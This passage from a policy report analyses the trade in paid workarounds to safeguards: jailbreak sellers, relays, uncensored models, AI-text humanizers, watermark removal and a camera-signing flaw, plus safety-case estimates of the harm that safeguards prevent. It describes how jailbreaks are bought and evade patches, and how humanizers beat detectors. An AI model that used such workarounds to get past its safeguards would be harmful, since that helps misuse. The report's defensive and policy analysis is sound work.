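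Traffic also held up. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. This is unsurprising because few visitors come from display advertisements. Sellers also recruit customers as promoters, and one site offers them up to 40% of the revenue they bring in. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 8.9% of 17,386 users on six Reddit forums had mentioned at least one of these apps.

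The app stores seem to have done better. ISD easily found fake-nude apps on both stores in March 2026, but by June it could no longer find them with the same searches. It is unknown whether the apps' users gave up or moved to websites.

A host or similar supplier can sometimes close a site. MrDeepfakes, a forum where over 650,000 users shared and requested fake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" withdrew permanently. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites. It compares each site's sections for fake images with its other pornographic sections to estimate how activity would otherwise have developed.

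Activity rose on all three sites. One site's section for fakes had 737 more posts a week than expected, another's AI section had 103 more, and a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, had about 3,300 more. In a sample of threads from the 4chan board, 86% began with a request for a fake of this kind.

The closure can't explain all of this increase. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, and the first site's increase began in March, before either event. MrDeepfakes was also too small to supply so many posts. It had 48,734 in total when researchers last counted, or fewer than 200 a week over its lifetime. Much of the increase must therefore have been growth that was already happening, or former MrDeepfakes members posting far more than they used to. Closing the best-known forum didn't noticeably slow activity elsewhere.

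### Blocking essay mills in Australia

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, started blocking essay mills in August 2022, working with internet providers. The first 40 sites had about 450,000 visits a month from Australia. They came from a list of more than 2,333 suspected cheating sites, according to Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites*. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* later put the number of blocked sites at 475.

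Australian traffic to cheating services was 50% lower from September to November 2022 than a year earlier (TEQSA's *More cheating websites blocked*). ChatGPT can't explain that fall, because OpenAI released it on the last day of November. Students' return to campus after the pandemic might explain some of it. TEQSA was also assessing its own work. TEQSA names generative AI as another possible cause of the decline since then, because a student with a chatbot has less need for an essay mill.

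The remaining sellers changed how they find customers. In April 2024 TEQSA warned that sellers were approaching students by email and in class messaging groups. By the time of TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026), there were accounts of recruiters on campus and of sellers blackmailing former customers into signing up other students. Blocking probably protected students who would have found a site through a casual search, but those who still buy may face a more dangerous seller.

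### How exposed each AI trade is

| Trade | What sellers depend on | What would survive a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Humanizers and autotypers | Search, social media and cards | Rewriting features in larger products, and ordinary chatbots |
| Watermark removers | Search and hosting | Free tools and photo editors |
| Jailbreak sellers | Telegram, cryptocurrency and often a model's provider | Sellers who run open-weight models themselves |
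| Relays | AI accounts and Chinese payment apps | Relays with new accounts |
| Free uncensored models | A host | Every copy already downloaded |

Humanizer sellers look the most vulnerable to being cut off, because students find them on TikTok or through a search engine and pay by card. The evidence on blocking them is only indirect. TEQSA's former chief commissioner, Peter Coaldrake, praised Facebook, LinkedIn and other platforms for removing promotions for cheating services, and warned in the same briefing about AI paraphrasing tools (Campus Morning Mail's *TEQSA chief warns AI generating cheating texts*). But selling a humanizer is legal in most places, so a payment firm would have to rely on its own rules to drop a seller. A new seller could also start within days, although the booters' experience suggests it would struggle to attract the old seller's visitors.

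Underground sellers have already stopped using the services that could most easily cut them off. Xanthorox took only cryptocurrency, so a card company had nothing to cut off. That choice loses the seller some customers, since a casual buyer may not own any cryptocurrency. When Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its section for booters in 2016, the sellers moved to their own channels on Telegram and Discord, and customers no longer had a central place to compare them. The most useful chokepoint for underground sellers of AI is usually the company whose model they resell.

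Free uncensored models don't need advertising or payments, but Hugging Face could remove a large share of the supply by closing the handful of accounts behind most of the downloads. Determined users would still find copies elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban, and one of them could upload a model again for everyone. A startup that rents out such a model is easier to stop because it needs a payment processor and expensive computers.

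### Displacement, private rules and lawful customers

Critics of this approach say that it moves a trade without shrinking it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a precedent from 2018, when two large American sites for sex advertising closed soon after Congress passed laws against them. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction. Booter attacks recovered within six weeks, which supports the critics on total volume.

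Sellers also lose business when they have to move. Nearly half the booters in the first wave never came back, and the rest lost most of their visitors. Displacement matters less for a product that needs regular customers and a known name than for a file that anyone can copy. It also matters less when the aim is to stop casual evaders, who may not look for a second seller.

A more serious objection is that payment firms decide what people may publish or buy. Civitai had to remove some content because its payment processors demanded it, whether or not a court would have found that content illegal. Payment firms can also be lax about worse things. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* described an image site that used Stripe, where a reporter could easily find sexual fakes of celebrities. The site said its terms forbade them.

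Australia's method answers much of this objection. Parliament first banned cheating services, and the regulator then published a list of the sites it had blocked. A seller can see which law they are accused of breaking and dispute the accusation. Levchenko and colleagues likewise saw a legal basis for refusing payments for pirated software and regulated medicines, but considered herbal products harder because they were largely unregulated. Humanizers present a similar difficulty because they are also largely unregulated.

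The harm to legitimate users depends on how much of a business is lawful. Closing the account of a website that sells only fake nudes affects few legitimate users. When Civitai lost card payments, people who used it to draw landscapes could no longer pay by card either. A payment firm could limit the damage by making test purchases, closing the accounts of particular sellers, and giving a platform that also has lawful uses time to remove those sellers before cutting it off. These steps wouldn't help much with a product like Grammarly, where the same subscription pays for a humanizer and a spell-checker.

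## Which safeguards hold against paying evaders

The trade in workarounds suggests a pessimistic argument about safeguards in general:

1. Every safeguard has a workaround.
2. Where people will pay for a workaround, somebody packages it and sells it.
3. A packaged workaround removes the need for skill.
4. People with serious aims will pay.
5. So safeguards fail against the people they most need to stop.

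This is a fairly accurate description of what happened to the logos on AI videos, but it fits the best-defended models much less well, at least for requests about biological weapons.

### Every safeguard has a workaround

The evidence mostly supports the premise that every safeguard has a workaround. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the impossibility proof for watermarks supports the same conclusion. But a safeguard with a workaround isn't necessarily useless.

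Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a defence can be worth something without blocking every attack. Otherwise, nearly all partial security measures would be worthless, and it would be hard to explain why most internet users ignore most security advice without regular harm. His explanation is that criminals who want money need their average gain to exceed their average cost, counting failed attempts. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank accounts that can be opened with the name of the customer's dog. Such accounts exist, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

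Herley's argument covers crime for profit. Someone who wants to kill people doesn't have to break even, and Herley accepts that some high-security settings need the stricter standard. Such a person can also look for the weakest model. In FAR.AI's tests, the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

A few defences hold against any prompt a seller can write, because they remove either the knowledge or access to the model. A model can't provide dangerous biology it never learned, and a student in a supervised exam has no chatbot to consult. These defences can still fail if a user supplies the missing texts or a student smuggles in a phone.

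### Somebody will package it

Sellers follow demand, and most customers want essays, pictures or phishing emails. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 discussions from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025 and closely read more than 3,000 of them. They found that AI had been adopted mainly in large, low-profit schemes that were already heavily automated, such as social media bots and websites built to manipulate search results.

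Jailbreaks that few people want are much less attractive to sellers, because fewer customers share the cost of finding them. If a biology jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and attracts ten customers, each has to pay $1,400 for the seller to break even, compared with 30 cents each for a $300 phishing jailbreak with 1,000 customers. The biology customers would probably also bring the seller far more police attention.

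A product made for common requests may also serve rare ones. A relay gives a poisoner the same access it gives a programmer, and an uncensored model refuses neither. The lack of a dedicated market for a dangerous subject therefore protects people only where the company guards that subject separately, so that a jailbreak good enough for phishing doesn't also work for biology. Some people also publish workarounds for free, whether or not there is a market.

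### Packaging removes the need for skill

A packaged tool removes the skill needed to beat the safeguard, but the buyer may need other skills to use the output. A humanizer's customer needs hardly any, because she can hand in the essay as it is. Using malicious code takes more skill. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with jailbroken "dark AI" chatbots. Forum users complained that the code needed expert correction, and beginners got more use from the ready-made scripts that criminals already shared.

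Forum posts are imperfect evidence because a criminal with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would have advertised a method that worked. The posts' age is a bigger problem, because models became much better at hacking in 2026 and buyers probably need less skill now than the posts suggest.

The evidence from biology is more worrying. In a test by the AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for a virus-related task. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. A protocol is still far from a weapon, but someone who gets past a strong model's safeguards gets teaching as well as answers.

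### People with serious aims will pay

People who pay to evade safeguards may get nothing for their money. Some WormGPT customers never received access, and some relays deliver a different model from the one they advertise. Purchased jailbreaks also stop working once developers patch them. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum users after late 2024 found it increasingly hard to get jailbreaks for mainstream models, and the ones they found usually worked for a few days to a week. Many switched to downloadable models, whose jailbreaks nobody can patch, but those models were slower and less useful.

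Suppose a six-month project needs a working jailbreak throughout. If each one costs $50 and lasts a week, and half the sellers are frauds, the buyer needs about 52 purchases, or $2,600. Plenty of people could afford that. But with each purchase, the buyer reveals something about the plan to a stranger who could be a thief, an informant or a police officer. An amateur also can't easily tell whether an answer about chemistry is right. So for a lone buyer, delay, exposure and doubt are probably bigger obstacles than the price. A government or a well-funded group can employ its own experts and avoid the sellers altogether.

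Safeguards that eventually fail can still be valuable because they delay misuse. The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and criminals being able to use it. Defenders can use that time to repair software or strengthen other protections. The buffer runs out because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper.

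### Defences that don't inspect AI output

Schools, banks and news agencies also have defences that don't require anybody to judge whether AI made something.

#### Supervised and oral exams

An oral exam tests what a student knows, no matter how well a humanizer disguised her essay. Gecker (2026) reports that Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell University, has his students give an instructor an "oral defense" without using a laptop, pen or paper. The head of the University of Pennsylvania's teaching centre describes "a massive shift toward in-person assessments" there, both written and oral (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Oral questions can also follow coursework. The University of Sydney's *‘Tell me what you learned’* describes two courses in which students work on a case study about managing staff. In one version, they present their work and then answer follow-up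 questions.

The main drawback of oral exams is the staff time they take. Fifteen minutes with each of 1,000 students adds up to 250 hours. A New York University professor reduced this by having an AI voice agent examine 36 students for $15 in total, according to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*. At that rate, 1,000 exams would cost about $420, compared with roughly $50–130 to scan 1,000 essays with a detector. But a student taking such an exam alone at home could read out a chatbot's answers, so someone would still have to supervise.

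A school could instead question a random tenth of its students, which would take 25 hours. The student in the earlier example valued a month of AI essays at $60 and put the damage from getting caught at $1,000. If questioning always exposed her, a one-in-ten chance of being questioned would cost her $100 on average, so she wouldn't use even a free humanizer.

Oral exams also produce wrong results. UniSQ (2026), an Australian university, says they are "not a foolproof solution" and can increase social anxiety. A nervous student may explain her own work badly and look like a cheat. Supervised written exams avoid some of this, and Suleymenova and Bromfield (2025) note in *The use of oral assessments* that some academics consider them the only viable answer. But a two-hour exam can't replace a term-long research project.

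#### Confirming payments

A criminal can clone a finance director's voice and order an urgent transfer. U.S. Bank advises employees to call the director back on an official number. A better voice clone doesn't help the criminal, because the call goes to the real director. The bank also recommends that companies require a second person's approval, so that nobody can request, approve and make a payment alone.

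The best figures concern a related defence, an EU law that since 2020 has required payers to confirm many electronic payments with two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require two proofs. Payments abroad may be riskier for other reasons, so the check probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Its effect on bank transfers was less clear.

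Criminals have adapted by persuading customers to approve the payments themselves. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams. Computer Weekly reports that criminals who impersonate executives increasingly use more than one channel. An employee who gets a suspicious email and then a phone call may take the call as confirmation. Phone confirmation therefore works only if the employee makes the call to a number they already have.

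A callback takes a few minutes and sometimes delays an urgent payment. Better evidence on the burden of fraud controls in general comes from Britain, where payment firms must now reimburse many customers who were tricked into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator puts the resulting fall in losses at £73 million a year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the firms' costs rose and that stronger controls seem to have slowed some payments, but found little evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses.

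#### Signing pictures in the camera

A camera can sign each photograph as it takes it, so an honest photographer can show where a picture came from. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes cameras that keep the signing key in a protected chip to prevent copying. When picture editors crop or brighten an image, they change the file's digital fingerprint, so a newsroom also needs software that records and signs the edits.

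A user who posts as Horshack found a flaw in the signing feature of Nikon's Z6 III camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a signed file that was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But owners who didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud could keep signing, and online checkers still accepted the signatures.

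Early users also lost the proof attached to their genuine photographs. The C2PA standard lets a company revoke the signatures made after a certain time and keep earlier ones valid. That helps if a key leaks on a known date, but not if a camera had the flaw from the start.

Photographers have to buy a camera that signs its pictures. Nikon Rumors gave the price of the Z6 III as $2,697, although most buyers would want a camera anyway. Even a perfect system couldn't show whether an unsigned picture is fake, since most genuine photographs have no signature. A camera can also correctly sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

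### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

| Safeguard | Can the defender change it after release? | Can sellers test against it freely? | Does each attempt cost the evader something? | Does one workaround serve everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters on a hosted model | Yes | Yes, but the company can watch | Little for phishing, more for biology | Yes, until the fix |
| Phone and identity checks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
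| Refusals in a downloaded model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of a downloaded model | No | Yes | Yes | Only if someone restores it and shares the result |
| AI-text detector | Yes | Mostly | A few cents | Often, until retraining |
| Version history | Partly | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Visible logo or provenance metadata | New files only | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Hidden watermark, public checker | New files only | Yes | Some work or lost quality | Probably |
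| Hidden watermark, restricted detector | New files only | No, unless access leaks | Some work or lost quality | Perhaps, but sellers can't confirm it |
| Supervised or oral exam | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Payment confirmed through a second channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Signing in the camera | Partly | Yes, with a camera | Little after buying the camera | Yes, for that camera model |

A company that hosts its model can fix a jailbreak, and it may notice a seller trying new wordings and close the account. Phone and identity checks are more expensive for sellers to test because each attempt can use up a number or an identity. Google has tightened its phone check before, and relays have to replace banned accounts.

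A developer can't control a model once someone has downloaded it. Copies with the refusals removed are available for free, but anyone who wants knowledge that is missing from the model has to find it and put it back.

Detector companies can retrain their products, but humanizer sellers can test against most detectors for a few cents a text, and one humanizer evaded two leading detectors in 2026. An autotyper's seller can open a document and see the same edit history a teacher sees. Makers of editing software could record more detail in future, but that wouldn't improve the records of old essays.

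Logos and metadata are easy to remove. Hidden watermarks are harder to remove, but the same general methods have weakened several of them, so one removal tool would probably work for many customers, especially if a public checker lets the seller confirm that the watermark is gone.

An examiner can ask every student different questions, and a student who can't explain her essay may face a misconduct hearing. A criminal who tests a company's callback rule may alert the company, and fooling an employee there doesn't get him past employees at other companies. By contrast, anyone with the same camera model could exploit the Nikon flaw, and revoking certificates only partly fixed it.

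The safeguards that hold up best are account checks, supervised exams and payment confirmation, which make each evader pay again. Being able to change a safeguard is of limited help because sellers may adapt just as quickly, most clearly in the case of detectors.

### Safeguards that stop only casual evaders

Even a safeguard that anyone can remove may be worth having, because many people won't bother. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) works out when this is true for open-weight models. Imagine two releases of the same model that differ only in whether it has removable refusals. The refusals are worth including when

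δ × m > β × f × d.

Here m is the yearly harm from opportunistic users, and δ is the share of it that the refusals deter. The right-hand side is the value of the defensive work that the refusals obstruct, where d is the amount of defensive work, β is the value of each unit, and f is the share lost to friction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year opportunistic misuse would cost $10 million and defenders do $40 million worth of work with the model. If refusals deter 30% of the misuse, they save $3 million. They are worth having if defenders lose 5% of their work to them ($2 million), but not if defenders lose 10% ($4 million).

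That friction can be high in biology. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested AI biology assistants with harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The researchers wanted to show that the safeguards blocked no more than 20% of them. For two of the setups, they couldn't rule out rates as high as 51.8% and 40.9%.

A safeguard like this must not serve as proof, because paying evaders increase the share of its flags that are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, a detector with a high threshold flagged 80 of the 100 AI essays and nine essays by honest students. Now suppose 75 of the 100 students who used AI buy a humanizer that always works. The detector catches 20 of the other 25 and still flags the nine honest students, so nine of its 29 flags are wrong, compared with nine of 89 before.

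| | Nobody uses a humanizer | 75 students use one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 9 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 69% |
| Share of unflagged essays written by AI | 2% | 8% |

The detector's false positive rate is still 1%, but a flagged student is now about three times as likely to be innocent, and a clean result is weaker evidence that a student didn't cheat. A school can still use the detector to discourage casual cheating, or as a reason to talk to a student about her essay, but it shouldn't decide a case on the flag alone.

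### Measuring the harm a safeguard prevents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rest on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from those that rest on the measures controlling it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case for an AI assistant whose dangerous abilities require safeguards.

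The developer pays a team of testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. It measures separately how much time account bans would add. Then it estimates how much harm people would do with the safeguarded model, using

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

R is the expected harm in a year, a is the number of serious attempts, and D is the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success, where f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying and p(t) is the chance of succeeding in that time. Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers spend part of their time getting past them. The developer also estimates R for a world without the model and subtracts it to find the harm the model adds, which has to stay below a threshold the developer has set.

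Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage. Six will spend one month on it, three will spend three months, and one will spend a year. Without AI, each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while with an unguarded model it adds one point. The developer's threshold is $12 million of added harm a year.

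Getting past the safeguards takes two months. The six least patient people never manage it, so they work without AI and each have a 0.2% chance of success. The next three have one month left to use the model, which raises their chance to 1% each. The most patient person has ten months left and a 10% chance. Together, the ten people have 0.142 expected successes a year, or $14.2 million of expected harm.

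If evaders can buy a workaround, and it takes them half a month to find a seller, pay and get it working, the chances rise to 0.5%, 2.5% and 11.5%.

| Case | Expected harm a year | Harm the model adds | Harm the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | $5.4 million | – | – |
| Model without safeguards | $27.0 million | $21.6 million | – |
| Safeguards, nothing on sale | $14.2 million | $8.8 million | $12.8 million |
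| Workaround on sale all year | $22.0 million | $16.6 million | $5.0 million |
| Workaround on sale for three months | about $16.2 million | about $10.8 million | about $10.8 million |

The developer meets its threshold if nothing is on sale, and misses it if a workaround is always available. If it fixes workarounds quickly enough that buyers can get one for only three months of the year, it meets the threshold again. (The last row simply averages the two cases above it, although real attempts would overlap the dates.)

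The most patient attacker gains the least from the sale in relative terms, since his chance rises only from 10% to 11.5%. More than half of the extra harm comes from the three people who would give up after three months. The pessimistic argument is about the most determined attacker, whom these safeguards barely slowed even without the sale. In this example, the safeguards prevent harm mostly by stopping people who are serious but not very persistent, and a seller helps those people most.

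In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer has one month to fix a dangerous deployment by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access. In their simulation, risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because serious attempts take time. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary and that the method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests, and they call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests that would supply some of these inputs as methodologically immature and often opaque.

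The calculation also leaves out displacement. *The Iterated Weakest Link* reports that after British shops and cash machines began requiring a chip and PIN, criminals cloned British cards and used them at foreign machines without that protection. If half the harm prevented on one model moves to a competitor's model, the first developer can still report preventing $12.8 million, but total harm falls by only $6.4 million. A government deciding whether to require the safeguard should use the smaller figure and subtract the cost to honest users.

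### Testing against what is on sale

A developer can overestimate its safeguards if its testers only try workarounds they invent themselves. Clymer and colleagues let their testers search social media and black markets and buy jailbreaks on a novice's budget, which they put at under $30,000. The developer also buys jailbreaks if the price falls below what a novice might pay, so that it can fix them.

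A purchase test should record the price, whether the product worked, how long the buyer waited for a useful answer, and how many days the product kept working. As with fake accounts, failed purchases raise the real price, and the estimate of how long it takes to get past the safeguard should include the time lost on them. The buyer should not have specialist skills, since an expert might fix a faulty product without thinking about it.

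The test should cover everything between the customer and the model. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* examined two added safeguards that together seemed to separate harmful biology requests from harmless ones. When it examined each part, the AI company's own safeguards accounted for a 55.3-point difference in how often the system blocked the two kinds of request. One added safeguard contributed nothing, and the other reduced the difference by 4.3 points. A customer that tested only the complete system could have paid for both added safeguards and wrongly credited them with the effect of the AI company's own.

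Buying workarounds has drawbacks. It funds the sellers, and some of them may recognise a tester or deal only with people they know. Testers also can't use stolen accounts or other illegal methods, so Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the estimates to account for those methods. The results go out of date, so the developer has to keep testing for as long as the model is available.

Universities could do something similar before paying for a detector. They could buy subscriptions to a few popular humanizers, run some AI-written essays through them, and see how many the detector misses. They would also need recent essays that students wrote under supervision, to check how often the detector flags honest work.
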